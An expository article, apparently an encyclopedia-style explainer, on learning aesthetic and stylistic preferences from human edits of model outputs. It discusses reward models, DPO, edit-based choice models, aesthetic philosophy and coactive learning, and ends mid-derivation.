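# Learning aesthetic and stylistic preferences from human edits

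## Edits and labels as two kinds of feedback

Learning from human edits trains AI models on the changes people make to the models' output. Most other methods that adjust a model using human judgement ask people to give scores or pick favourites. Edits are of particular interest for aesthetic and stylistic qualities, such as the balance of a page layout or the tone of a paragraph, because people tend to recognise these qualities more easily than they describe them.

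Suppose a model designs a checkout screen for an online shop and puts the total price in small grey type under the payment button, where it is hard to find. Three people review the draft. The first ranks it below another draft, and the second gives it 4 out of 10. The third opens it in a design program, enlarges the price and moves it above the button.

The ranking records only the order of the screens. Someone who reads it later cannot tell whether the price, the colours or the typeface decided the order, or whether the top screen was any good. The score records how good the scorer thought a screen was, but each scorer interprets the scale in their own way, so one person's 4 may be another's 6. The edit shows which element the editor changed and how, in this case by making the price larger and moving it higher up. It also produces a second version of the screen that the shop could use. However,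 it does not record the reason for the change. The file would be the same whether the editor moved the price because customers need it, because the old layout looked lopsided or because an employer's style guide required it.

Ranks and scores are explicit labels, meaning that a person states a judgement directly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual forms: ratings from 1 to 5, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and scales on which people mark how strongly they prefer answer A to answer B. One early project used a scale with eight steps, because an even number prevented ties. Its researchers then discarded the strength of each preference and kept only the winner. This produces a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same request with one marked as better. The marked output is only better than the alternative shown, and Lambert notes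 that both may be wrong.

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2026) argues that ranking tools collect opinions about existing screens but miss the changes a designer would make. The paper's own ranking tool asked designers to choose the better of two screens or, if both were poor, the better starting point for repairs. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism about prose. Its example is a model's paragraph about a father and daughter at a Japanese restaurant, where the chef's eyes twinkle "beneath a stern brow". A rival paragraph begins with the narrator parking the car. The two differ in almost every sentence, so we learn very little from a vote for either. An edited version of the model's paragraph adds that the pair have been coming for two years, since the mother died,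 and a reader can see exactly where the editor added that detail.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that people who use a writing assistant to draft an email correct the draft because they need the finished email, so nobody has to pay them to do it. But people don't naturally compare two answers for a training set, so companies hire annotators and then usually have to check their work.

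### How human feedback changes a model

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to turn a request into probabilities for what comes next, one fragment of a word at a time. The same kind of model can design a screen by writing the code for a web page. Training changes the model's numbers to make some outputs more probable and others less.

The first and longest stage of training uses huge quantities of existing text and produces a model that continues text but doesn't necessarily answer the user. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had completed only this stage, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then moved on to text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training that included human preferences, answered in two sentences and stopped.

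The simplest kind of further training is supervised fine-tuning. People supply good outputs for a range of requests, and the training makes the model more likely to produce them. When the training data consists of edits, the edited version is used as the good output.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a finished answer to copy, and comparisons are often easier to collect. A reward model makes use of them. It is a model that gives any output a score, and its developers train it so that the scores predict which of two outputs people will choose. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

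P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of three points gives about 95. Only the gap counts, since adding ten to both scores leaves every prediction as it was. A reward model that has learned only from preference pairs can therefore estimate which of two checkout screens people would choose, but its scores have no fixed point at which a screen becomes good enough to use.

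Developers then have the main model produce many outputs, score them with the reward model and adjust the main model towards the ones that score well. They penalise the main model for moving too far from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for outputs like those it learned from. Lambert calls the score a proxy at best. If developers train the main model too heavily to raise the score, they get outputs that score well but aren't what people wanted.

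*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order count for more. A cruder version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. In tests on summarisation, dialogue and sentiment control, with models of up to 6 billion parameters (small by present standards), DPO did as well as the older procedure or better.

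Edits also make it possible to measure how much the editor changed. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the draft into the edited version. Suppose one editor changes "The rain was falling softly" to "The rain fell softly." Counted in words, the distance is 2, because the editor deleted "was" and replaced "falling" with "fell." If another editor changes the same draft to "The rain was falling hard," the distance is only 1, even though this edit changes the meaning and the first only tightened the phrasing. Edit distance is therefore a poor guide to the importance of a change. It also depends on the unit counted. Misra and colleagues count fragments of words, which would give different totals.

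Misra and colleagues list three ways to train on an edit: the edited version is a target to imitate, the draft and the edited version form a preference pair, and the edit distance is a penalty for the model to reduce. A ranking yields only the preference pair. The pair from an edit is also unusual because a model wrote the draft and a person helped write the edited version, whereas in the standard procedure a model writes both texts.

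### Why aesthetic quality is hard to specify

A company can write down some rules for a good checkout screen, such as making the total the largest number on the page. But a model could follow those rules and still produce an ugly screen, so it also needs feedback such as edits or labels.

People leave the rest unsaid for practical reasons. Users do not list all their preferences when they make a request, and Misra and colleagues add that users may not be aware of their preferences, or may find them hard to describe because they change with the context. Wu and colleagues say that professionals have general guidelines for interface design, but that applying them takes experience in weighing one virtue against another, and much of that knowledge is tacit. A more patient or articulate person might overcome these obstacles, though an older argument from philosophy suggests that patience would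 not be enough.

Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) separates two kinds of remark. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can see that a painting uses pale colours or has kneeling figures in the foreground. Seeing that it is graceful, balanced or lifeless takes taste, which for Sibley means an ability to notice things rather than a personal liking. These qualities depend on features that anyone can see, so a vase that is delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines might lose its delicacy if those changed. But Sibley claimed that no list of such non-aesthetic features is ever sufficient for a term like "graceful" or "delicate" to apply.

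He contrasted "delicate" with "square" and "intelligent". "Square" has a strict definition, four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has no strict definition, but some facts, such as being good at chess, can only count in favour of someone's intelligence, and given enough of them nobody can sensibly deny that the person is intelligent. "Delicate" does not work even in this way. Someone can accept that a vase is pale pink, somewhat curving and lightly mottled and still wonder whether it is delicate. It might be insipid, since the features that typically go with delicacy are nearly the same as those that go with insipidity. Similarly, regular metre can give one poem its strength and make another monotonous.

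Sibley accepted that a description can rule out an aesthetic term. For example, a painting made up entirely of very pale bars on a pale ground cannot be garish. But he thought a description could not establish that a term applies, even with a name or a sample for every shade and curve, because the quality depends on the particular combination, and a colour that makes one picture work may spoil the next.

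Sibley also imagined a man with no taste who wants to hide the fact. The man closely observes which objects people call delicate, works out some generalisations, and often says the right thing. But he is guessing, and a slight change in an object could make him wrong at any time. A reward model is in much the same position. Sibley's argument, if it is right, is a reason not to write the specification by hand, but it does not show that a system which learns from examples must guess badly. Experiments can measure how well such a system guesses.

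Eddy Zemach, a later philosopher, thought that Sibley had underrated the man without taste. He argued that a colour-blind physicist can sort red things from green by measuring wavelengths, and that a snob who sees no delicacy anywhere could likewise sort delicate objects from coarse ones by their physical features. Kulka replies in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* that the comparison assumes what Zemach needs to prove. No law ties line and colour to balance the way one ties wavelengths to colours, and well-balanced paintings by Bellini, Jawlensky and Braque may share nothing relevant except being well balanced. Kulka grants that a complete description of a work, such as a musical score, fixes its aesthetic qualities, but he denies that a nearly complete one does. Changing the line of the Mona Lisa's lips would remove her smile while leaving more than 99 per cent of the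 canvas the same.

Kulka does agree with Zemach about faults. We can safely call a play boring without seeing it if its first three minutes repeat unchanged for two hours. Treating faults differently from merits seems fair, and it fits the checkout screen, where it is easy to write a rule against tiny prices but hard to write one for elegance.

A weaker position is that works with a certain feature tend to be better for it, and that critics rely on these tendencies instead of strict rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) attributes this view to the philosopher John Bender and raises a difficulty. A critic could discover such tendencies only by studying works already judged to be good, so the tendencies can be no sounder than those judgements. A reward model, too, can be no sounder than the human judgements it learns from, so it matters what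 kind of judgements they are.

Kulka ends by suggesting that a critic might do better to compare a work with versions it could have been than with other works. Two separate works, even two Picasso prints of the same size, year and subject, are hard to rank on any rational basis because each has different elements to balance. Better versions of the same work would expose its faults, and worse ones would bring out its merits. Kulka was writing about art, not training data, but an edit supplies this kind of comparison. Enlarging the price on a screen leaves the rest of the screen unchanged, while a ranking usually compares two different screens.

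How much a model can gain from such comparisons depends on the answers to four questions. The first is what an edit reveals about the editor's preferences, given that people sometimes change a draft without improving it. The second is how to train a model on edits, when the same edit can serve as a target, a preference pair or a penalty. The third is what tacit norms edits carry, meaning standards that people follow and enforce without having stated them. The fourth is whose standard an edit expresses. The larger price may reflect designers' shared view of what makes a screen better, or a stable preference of this one editor that departs from the group's. Designers often disagree with one another, and a single edited screen is not enough to tell which of the two it is.

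## What one edit reveals and what it leaves open

Suppose the designer from the earlier example enlarges the price on the checkout screen and saves the file. The file shows only that the price was small in the draft and is large in the edited version. To conclude that she prefers the edited version, we have to assume that she made the change deliberately, that she followed her own judgement and not a client's order, that the change came out as she wanted, and that only the quality of the screen influenced her. These assumptions usually hold, but each sometimes fails, and the failures need different remedies.

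### Four assumptions behind the inference

When people correct a robot by pushing it, they can also make changes they didn't intend. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee too high above a table. A person pushes the arm down to lower the mug but accidentally tilts it too, and the robot's sensors record both changes. Similarly, a designer who drags a text box may accidentally nudge the logo beside it.

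In prose it is harder to tell a slip from a choice. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until the drafts sounded like them. Some edits introduced what looked like typing errors or odd punctuation. But these edits moved the text toward the person's own unassisted writing more than toward human writing in general, so many of them were probably habits. Looking at what else the person does can help identify a preference, because it should keep recurring in the same direction, unlike an accident. This check isn't perfect, because some people misspell the same word every time without preferring the misspelling.

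Editors also follow other people's instructions. One of the collections of edited translations that Toral (2019) analyses in *Post-editese* came from translators who were told to make only the minimal changes needed for acceptable quality. Under those instructions, a translator could leave a clumsy but accurate sentence alone even if they disliked it. Payment can have a similar effect. For *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), 297 people with a background in computer science edited abstracts, and each could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted the result. A participant who hated jargon but thought that reviewers liked it had a reason to leave it in. The instructions and incentives should therefore be recorded with each edit, because an edit made to order is evidence of the client's standard as the editor understood it.

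An edit can also fail. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) returned to the keystrokes from the abstract experiment's 869 editing sessions. They scored the text before and after each burst of editing on measures such as how clearly its sentences show who does what. Weak passages improved most. In the strongest quarter of passages, adding, cutting, replacing and restructuring all lowered the scores on average. This may be partly a statistical effect, since a passage with an unusually high score will tend to score lower after almost any change. A program computed the scores from features such as grammar and word order, so they don't show whether the editors were disappointed.

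The inference depends only on the editor's own verdict, and the simplest way to get it is to show her both versions and ask. Baumler and colleagues did this. Their participants rated the edited text as closer to their own style than the draft, by a little over half a standard deviation, and as more usable by about the same amount. On average, then, the editors judged their edits successful. The drawback of this check is that someone has to collect an explicit label in addition to the edit.

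Finally, people's edits depend on more than the quality of the text. In the abstract experiment, some participants edited abstracts written by people, but only half of these participants knew that. Those who didn't know changed about 310 characters on average, while those who knew changed about 248. The abstracts were the same, so their quality can't explain the difference. Hazra and colleagues suspect that people hold back when they know they are correcting another person. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and the amount of editing varied enormously within each group.

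Knowing the source was also associated with different kinds of edits. Da Silva and colleagues report that, among participants with a master's degree or more, those who knew that AI had written the abstract restructured 16 percentage points less and substituted words and phrases 19 points more. The pattern reversed with human-written abstracts. Some edits also correct facts rather than style, such as replacing "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". People editing wedding vows and letters reported making factual corrections in about 31 per cent of the documents. A researcher can hide the source of the draft or record what the editor knew, but separating factual from stylistic changes requires some evidence of the editor's reasons.

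### An edit as a choice among versions

Even when all four assumptions hold, "she prefers B to A" leaves out much of what the edit shows. The designer could also have turned the price red or redrawn the whole page, but she chose B.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds on this idea with a general model, developed for robots, that treats each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Someone who ranks two outputs is choosing between those two, and someone who corrects a robot's path is choosing from every correction she could have made. For an edit, the set contains every version the editor could have made from the draft, including the draft itself.

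The set matters because a choice is informative only about how the options differ. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person chooses between a path over the rug and a path around it, and both reach the goal, her choice shows what she thinks about the rug but not about the goal. Similarly, if a photo retoucher's software has no cropping tool, her edits can't show whether she likes the crop.

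Versions also differ in how much work they take. We can put quality and effort into one formula, where y is the draft and y′ is the edited version:

P(y′ | y) ∝ exp(b[u(y′) − k d(y, y′)])

The left side is the probability that the editor turns draft y into y′. On the right, u(y′) is how good she thinks y′ is, d(y, y′) is the effort of getting there from the draft, and k is how much quality she would give up to save one unit of effort. The square bracket is therefore the quality of y′ minus the effort, with both measured in units of quality. The exponential function, exp, turns this into a positive number that grows quickly as the value in the bracket rises. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get actual probabilities we divide each version's number by the total for all the versions in the set. The parameter b describes how reliably the editor picks the version with the highest value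 in the bracket. She picks at random when b is 0 and nearly always picks that version when b is very large.

When there are two options that take equal effort and b is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use for rankings. Jeon and colleagues use the same exponential rule without a separate term for effort. Losey and colleagues include a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the robot's planned path and the corrected one.

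Here is an example with three versions of a poster, taking b and k as 1.

| Version | Quality (u) | Effort (d) | Quality minus cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11% |
| Wider margins | 3 | 1 | 2 | 84% |
| Complete redesign | 5 | 6 | −1 | 4% |

The editor thinks the complete redesign is best, but she will usually just widen the margins. A system that learns from her edits has to infer the quality scores from her choices, and it will get them wrong if it leaves out effort. With k set to 0, the formula gives the redesign an 88 per cent chance of being chosen. A system that used this setting and observed her widening the margins would conclude that she had a low opinion of the redesign.

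An edited version is therefore rarely the editor's ideal. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) make the weaker assumption that a correction is an improvement but may not be the best available option, which seems about right.

Effort also makes edits more informative in one respect. Leaving the draft alone costs nothing, so the formula gives

P(y′ | y) / P(y | y) = exp(b[u(y′) − u(y) − k d(y, y′)])

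When a reliable editor changes a draft, the improvement was probably worth more to them than the work. A choice between two finished outputs shows only that one is better, perhaps slightly, whereas an edit that took an hour suggests that the draft bothered the editor. Edit distance may not track the editor's effort, since changing the typeface of a whole document alters every letter but takes only a few clicks.

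Doubling b in the formula has the same effect as doubling every u and k, so choices alone can't separate a careful editor with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Nobody observes the full set of versions the editor could have reached, either, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may get this set wrong. Suppose a retoucher works in a phone app that can't lighten shadows. A system that assumes she could have lightened them will conclude that she likes them dark. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) sorts such mistakes into types and finds that some matter more than others, and that some neither help nor hurt on average.

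### When an edit changes several features

The formula gives a total quality for each version, but a system that produces new posters needs to know what made one version better. Suppose we describe a poster with three scores from 0 to 10, for white space, colour saturation and headline size. A designer changes a poster from (2, 5, 3) to (4, 5, 3). Only the white space has changed, so if these three features are all that matter, she wanted more white space. We don't know whether she would have liked a 6 even better. She may have stopped at 4 because it looked right, or because moving everything further wasn't worth the trouble.

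She then changes another poster from (3, 6, 2) to (4, 4, 4). There is slightly more white space, the colours are duller and the headline is larger. If we treat quality as a weighted sum, with one weight for each feature, the gain is

(1 × white-space weight) − (2 × saturation weight) + (2 × headline weight)

Suppose the edit took her 3 units of effort, so the gain should be more than 3. A designer who cares only about headlines, with a weight of 2, gains 4. So do one who cares only about duller colours, with a saturation weight of −2, and one who cares only about white space, with a weight of 4. All three would make the edit, and so would countless others who care about some mixture of these features. The designer who made the edit might even think it made one feature worse, if the other two made up for it.

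The seriousness of the ambiguity depends on how she made the change. If she used three separate controls, each adjustment took its own effort, and she could have skipped any of them. The choice model then implies that each was probably worth making. But perhaps she swapped the background photograph for a paler one with a lot of empty sky. That single step would dull the colours, open up white space, and leave room for a larger headline. We would need to know which tools she used, and the two files don't record that.

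One rule of thumb from robotics is to assume that the person meant to change a single feature and to credit only the one that changed most. Losey and colleagues proposed it for cases like the tilted mug, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reports that the rule reduced unintended learning in an earlier test. The rule seems less suited to design. In the poster example, saturation and headline size both change by 2, so the rule can't distinguish between them. If we had scored saturation from 0 to 100, it would have changed by far the most and received the credit, although the poster would look the same. Designers also often mean to change several things at once because, as Sibley argued, the effect of one feature depends on the others.

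More edits by the same person help explain the earlier one. If she later changes a poster from (4, 6, 2) to (4, 4, 2), she has made an edit just to get duller colours, which makes them a better explanation of the earlier bundle. If she leaves a small headline on another poster when enlarging it would take one click, the headline explanation becomes less likely. Li and Canberk (2021) found something similar with robots in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. People conveyed what they wanted better when the robot interpreted their corrections as a sequence than when it interpreted each one separately or used only the final path.

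A harder problem arises when the feature that mattered is missing from the list. The designer may have made all three changes so that people could read the poster from across the street, and our three scores do not include legibility. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) tested this by having each participant correct a robot once and then varying which features its model included. Corrections aimed at a missing feature still noticeably shifted the included ones, so a robot that learned from every correction learned things nobody had meant to teach it. The paper proposes estimating how well the included features explain each correction. This estimate plays the role of b in the formula above. A low value may mean that the editor was careless or that she cared about something the system doesn't measure, and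 in both cases the system should learn little from the edit.

A person can also teach the missing feature directly. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* describes a method in which someone who doesn't want a robot to pass over a laptop gives it a few example movements that start above the laptop and move away. A designer could similarly teach readability with a series of posters ordered from hard to read to easy to read.

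### What an untouched part means

Most edits leave most of the draft as it was. Under the choice model, the editor may still dislike the untouched parts, because fixing them can take more effort than it is worth. Suppose a designer notices that the icons on a screen are slightly uneven. Fixing them would improve the screen by 1 but take 2 in effort, a net loss of 1, so she usually leaves them. With b at 1 she would fix them about 27 per cent of the time, and with b at 3 about 5 per cent.

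When an editor leaves part of a draft unchanged, we can infer that no fix she considered was worth the effort. The harder that part is to fix, the more she could dislike it and still leave it alone. If a fix would take one click, she is probably close to content with it, but if it would take a day, she may dislike it a good deal.

Researchers treat a missing correction in different ways. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of translators correcting machine translations, labels the sentences they left unchanged "error-less". That may be reasonable for counting outright mistakes, but it would be a poor measure of taste. Schmittle and colleagues assume that a teacher ignores actions that are "good enough", and their method learns nothing from those actions. When they simulated such a teacher for a small robot car, the car stopped improving in two of three homes, well short of what the teacher wanted. They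 attribute this to her tolerance being too high for the task. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, do learn from the moments when an expert doesn't step in, but only because their method includes a model of when experts step in. That seems the right condition to me, since a missing correction is usable evidence once we have some idea of what would have prompted one.

That threshold varies from person to person. In the experiment with abstracts, the choice of abstract explained almost none of the variation in how much people edited, and Hazra and colleagues attribute most of it to the editors' own styles. A draft may therefore have few edits because its editor was reluctant to make changes.

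An editor may also see a fault and not know how to fix it. *RLIF* (2023) models an expert who intervenes when a robot's action is worse than her own by some margin. It notes that a person can correctly see that the robot is doing badly without being able to do the task herself. Similarly, plenty of people can tell that a logo is ugly but couldn't draw a better one, so they leave it unchanged.

An editor may also leave a fault in place because she doesn't notice it. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) planted 13 serious errors in machine translations, for example by turning a statement into its opposite, and gave the translations to professional translators to correct. The translators who had possible errors highlighted caught most of the 13. Any error a translator missed stayed in the text, though nobody had approved it.

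Omissions are probably the easiest faults to miss. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the reader has to notice that something is absent. The same goes for fiction. In the restaurant scene from the previous section, no error on the page pointed to the missing detail about the mother's death, and an editor who had not thought of it would have left the paragraph alone.

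### How the draft influences the editor

Effort explains why an edited version stays close to the draft. Reading the draft may also keep the edit close by changing what the editor thinks is good. The formula above accounts for effort but not for this change, because it treats u, the editor's view of quality, as fixed before she sees the draft.

Some of the earliest evidence comes from translators, who have long corrected machine output, a job known as post-editing. Toral compared post-edited translations with human translations made from scratch, using three collections of news and subtitles in five language directions. One measure was vocabulary variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In every comparison, the raw machine translations had the least variety, the translations from scratch had the most, and the post-edited ones fell in between. For English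 subtitles translated into German, the machine output scored 11 per cent below the human translations, and editing reduced the gap to 4 per cent. The order of nouns, verbs and other word types showed a similar pattern in most of the comparisons, with post-edited texts staying closer to the grammar of the original language than translations from scratch did. Toral's explanation is that the machine's version primes the translator, so traces of it remain in the edited text.

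The paper describes weaknesses in these collections. In two of them the editors did only light post-editing, so their instructions may explain much of the footprint. In the subtitle collection, professionals edited but volunteers may have translated from scratch. The third collection avoids both problems, since professionals did both jobs and edited fully, but it covers only Chinese news translated into English. The effect still appears there, though it is modest, with the edited versions having about 5 per cent less variety than the translations from scratch.

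The abstract experiment is a stronger test because the researchers randomly assigned participants to edit either human or AI abstracts. Each of 45 published papers had two abstracts, the original and one by GPT-4o. Before editing, the AI abstracts were about half a standard deviation better than the human ones on measures of sentence structure and of who does what, and worse by about the same amount on how well the sentences connected. Participants made about 300 individual edit actions per session. Da Silva and colleagues found that editing shifted the AI abstracts on two measures, but the original differences between the two kinds of text remained. Since the editors came from one pool, the lasting difference must come from the drafts.

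When editors didn't know the source of the draft, reviewers accepted 73 per cent of the edited abstracts that began as human text and 71 per cent of those that began as AI text. So the draft affected the edited version without making it clearly less acceptable. We would expect this if a paper can have many good abstracts and each editor settles for one close to her starting draft. It also means two editors with the same taste can produce quite different versions just because they began with different drafts.

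These participants were editing other people's research, and they may not have cared much whose voice came through. Baumler and colleagues chose tasks where people do care. Their participants wrote some personal texts alone. For others, they supplied the details, then spent at least two minutes editing a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers measured style with a program that places texts near each other when they seem to share an author. Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards the participant's unaided style, but the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to the participant's own, by 1.4 standard deviations. They also varied less from person to person than the texts people wrote alone.

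Participants rated their edited texts as just as true to their style as the ones they had written alone. If effort fully explained the gap, they should have known that the edited texts didn't quite sound like them. There are at least two other possible explanations. The draft may have shifted their sense of how they write, or kept them from noticing what was foreign in it. Or the program may respond to features that people don't count as part of their style. The experiment doesn't show which is right. The measured gap is probably somewhat too large, because participants wrote different kinds of text in the two conditions and the program had only two unaided samples from each person for comparison. Participants may also have been easier to please than they would be with a real apology, since the details were invented and nobody was going to receive the letters.

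In this study, editing moved each text towards the editor's own way of writing more than towards other people's. Yet the finished texts resembled other participants' edited texts more than they resembled the editor's unaided writing. The changes reflected the individual editor, but much of the remaining text was common to everyone who had started from an AI draft. The difference between the draft and the edited version is therefore better evidence of a person's taste than the edited version alone, and a model trained simply to copy edited versions would also copy what was left of the draft.

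## How a model is trained on edits

An edited version is usually better than its draft, but it is rarely the best version the editor can imagine. Supervised fine-tuning still treats every edited version as a correct answer. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) shows how a system can learn from users who only slightly improve its output.

### Learning from small improvements

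In each round of coactive learning, the system receives a request and presents its best output. The user returns a somewhat better one, without giving a score, and the system updates itself before the next request. The user might correct part of a machine translation, or skip a recommended film and rent another after browsing. The user prefers the second film to the first, though the catalogue may hold better ones that they never came across.

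How fast it learns depends on how much the users improve its outputs. Let y be the draft, y′ the edited version, y* the best possible version and u the quality in the user's eyes. An edit is α-informative if

u(y′) − u(y) ≥ α [u(y*) − u(y)]

The term in square brackets is the room for improvement, and α is the minimum share of it that the edit must cover. If a draft has a quality of 2, the best version has 10 and the edited version has 4, the editor has covered 2 points out of 8, which satisfies the condition for any α up to 0.25. Some edits fall short, so Shivaswamy and Joachims subtract a shortfall, ξ, from the right-hand side. If α is 0.25 and the editor accidentally lowers the quality of this draft from 2 to 1, the edit has lost 1 point when it should have gained at least 2, so ξ is 3.

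Their basic method, the preference perceptron, treats quality as a weighted sum of features, as in the poster example in the previous section. It works as follows.

1. Start with a weight of zero for every feature.
2. For each request, present the output with the highest weighted sum.
3. Receive the edited version, and subtract the draft's feature scores from its scores.
4. Add these differences to the weights and return to step 2.

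Here are the updates for the designer's first two poster edits, with the features in the order white space, colour saturation and headline size.

| Draft | Edited version | Difference | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | (0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 5, 3) | (4, 5, 3) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (3, 6, 2) | (4, 4, 4) | (1, −2, 2) | (3, −2, 2) |

After two edits, the weights favour white space, dull colours and large headlines. The second edit was ambiguous because the designer may have cared about only one of the three changes, but the perceptron adjusts each feature's weight in proportion to how much that feature changed. It needs later edits to resolve the ambiguity. If she cares only about headlines, the other features should go up about as often as down over many edits, so their weights will stay small while the headline weight grows.

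Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on how badly the method can do. Regret is the difference in quality between the best possible output and the one the system presented. Over T rounds,

average regret ≤ (average ξ) / α + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

Here w* is the vector of the user's true weights, ‖w*‖ is its length, and R is the maximum length of an output's vector of feature scores. Suppose 2R‖w*‖ is 20 and α is 0.5. The second term falls from 4 after 100 edits to 0.4 after 10,000. With an α of 0.1, both figures would be five times as large. The first term comes from bad edits, and collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't reduce it. If edits fall short by 0.1 on average and α is 0.5, it stays at 0.2.

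The 1/√T rate follows from a limit on how fast the weights can grow. The system presents the output that scores highest on its current weights, so the edited version can't score higher on them. The update therefore never pushes the weights further in the direction they already point, and their length after T edits is at most 2R√T. Each edit also increases the dot product of the learned weights and the user's true weights by the amount the edit improves quality. That dot product is at most a constant times the length of the learned weights, so the total improvement grows no faster than √T, and the average improvement per edit falls at least as fast as 1/√T. If each edit achieves at least a fixed share of the possible improvement, the average possible improvement must fall at least as fast too. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no method can beat the 1/√T rate in general.

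The proof's guarantee applies only when people edit the system's own first choice, and the poster example breaks this condition. With weights of (2, 0, 0), the second draft scores 6 and its edited version scores 8, so a system that followed step 2 and could have made the edited version would not have presented the draft. The arithmetic in the table is still right.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's actions really produce improvements, using records of 16 undergraduates who answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result that a student had clicked to the top of the list, then compared the old and new lists using relevance judgements from five assessors. The new list was better for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. In most of the other cases, the order had not changed. The clicks remained reliable even when the experimenters had deliberately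 reversed Google's top ten. This is good evidence for web search, but clicking on a useful result is much simpler than improving a paragraph.

A weighted sum is also a poor model of aesthetic quality if Sibley was right that the effect of one feature depends on the others. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to models without fixed features. The second term of its bound is the total error of whatever method learns to rank edited versions above drafts, divided by αT. Nobody can calculate that error in advance for a large neural network, so the result is more useful for designing a method than for predicting its performance. The paper's method presents a draft, collects the improved version and then trains the model with DPO.

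Training on edits worked well in simulations where a better-trained model played the editor. The learner improved even when this editor rewrote only the last five tokens (word fragments) of each summary. When the editor instead wrote a completely new summary that was slightly better than the draft, GPT-4 preferred the learner's summaries to the untrained model's 67 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a learner trained on rankings of its own outputs. Some of this advantage may come from training on a stronger model's writing.

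Tucker and colleagues also found that learning continued when around 40 per cent of the edits made the text worse. But their simulator picked the least bad of the worse texts available, and a person who misunderstands an email and "corrects" it can do more damage.

### Three uses of an edit log

Coactive learning assumes that the system updates as edits arrive. Companies more often have a log of past edits, where each entry contains a request x, a draft y and an edited version y′. Misra and colleagues compare the three ways to train on such a log, all introduced in the first section.

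Imitation is supervised fine-tuning on the edited versions. If π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model gives to the edited version, training maximises the average of

log π(y′ | x)

Every word of the edited version counts towards this total, including the words that the editor left alone.

The second method treats the edited version as better than the draft and applies DPO, which maximises the average of

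log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] )

π₀ is the frozen copy of the model from before training, and β controls how closely the new model stays to it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. The whole expression rises when the edited version gains probability relative to the draft. Words before the first change cancel out, because the two texts are identical up to that point, so DPO concentrates on the edit more than imitation does.

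But DPO controls only the probability of the edited version relative to the draft. If training doubles the probability of the edited version and halves that of the draft, the ratio between them grows by a factor of four. It grows by the same factor if the edited version falls to half its old probability and the draft to an eighth, and DPO scores both results equally. In the second case, the lost probability has gone to other texts, which nobody has checked.

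For the third method, the edit distance c between draft and edited version is a cost. A separate model f first learns to predict the cost of a draft, by minimising the average of

(f(x, y) − c)²

The main model then writes new drafts and learns to minimise the average of

f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The second part is a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy. Since f may be wrong about unfamiliar drafts, Misra and colleagues use a cautious version of f in their theory. They assign each draft the highest cost predicted by any model that fits the log about equally well.

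The three methods treat an unedited draft differently. Imitation treats it as an example to copy, and the cost method gives it a cost of zero, the best possible score. DPO learns nothing from it, because the two texts in the pair are the same. An editor may leave a draft alone without liking it, so DPO's treatment is the safest, but it also discards evidence from drafts that editors liked.

### When each method should do well

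Misra and colleagues compare each trained model with an ideal one, which they define as

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(−c(x, y) / β)

where c(x, y) is the average edit distance when users receive draft y. The ideal model favours drafts that people change little, but it doesn't stray far from the original model.

Two of their three results rely on an assumption about users that they call the balance equation. If q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user who receives y turns it into y′, then

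q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

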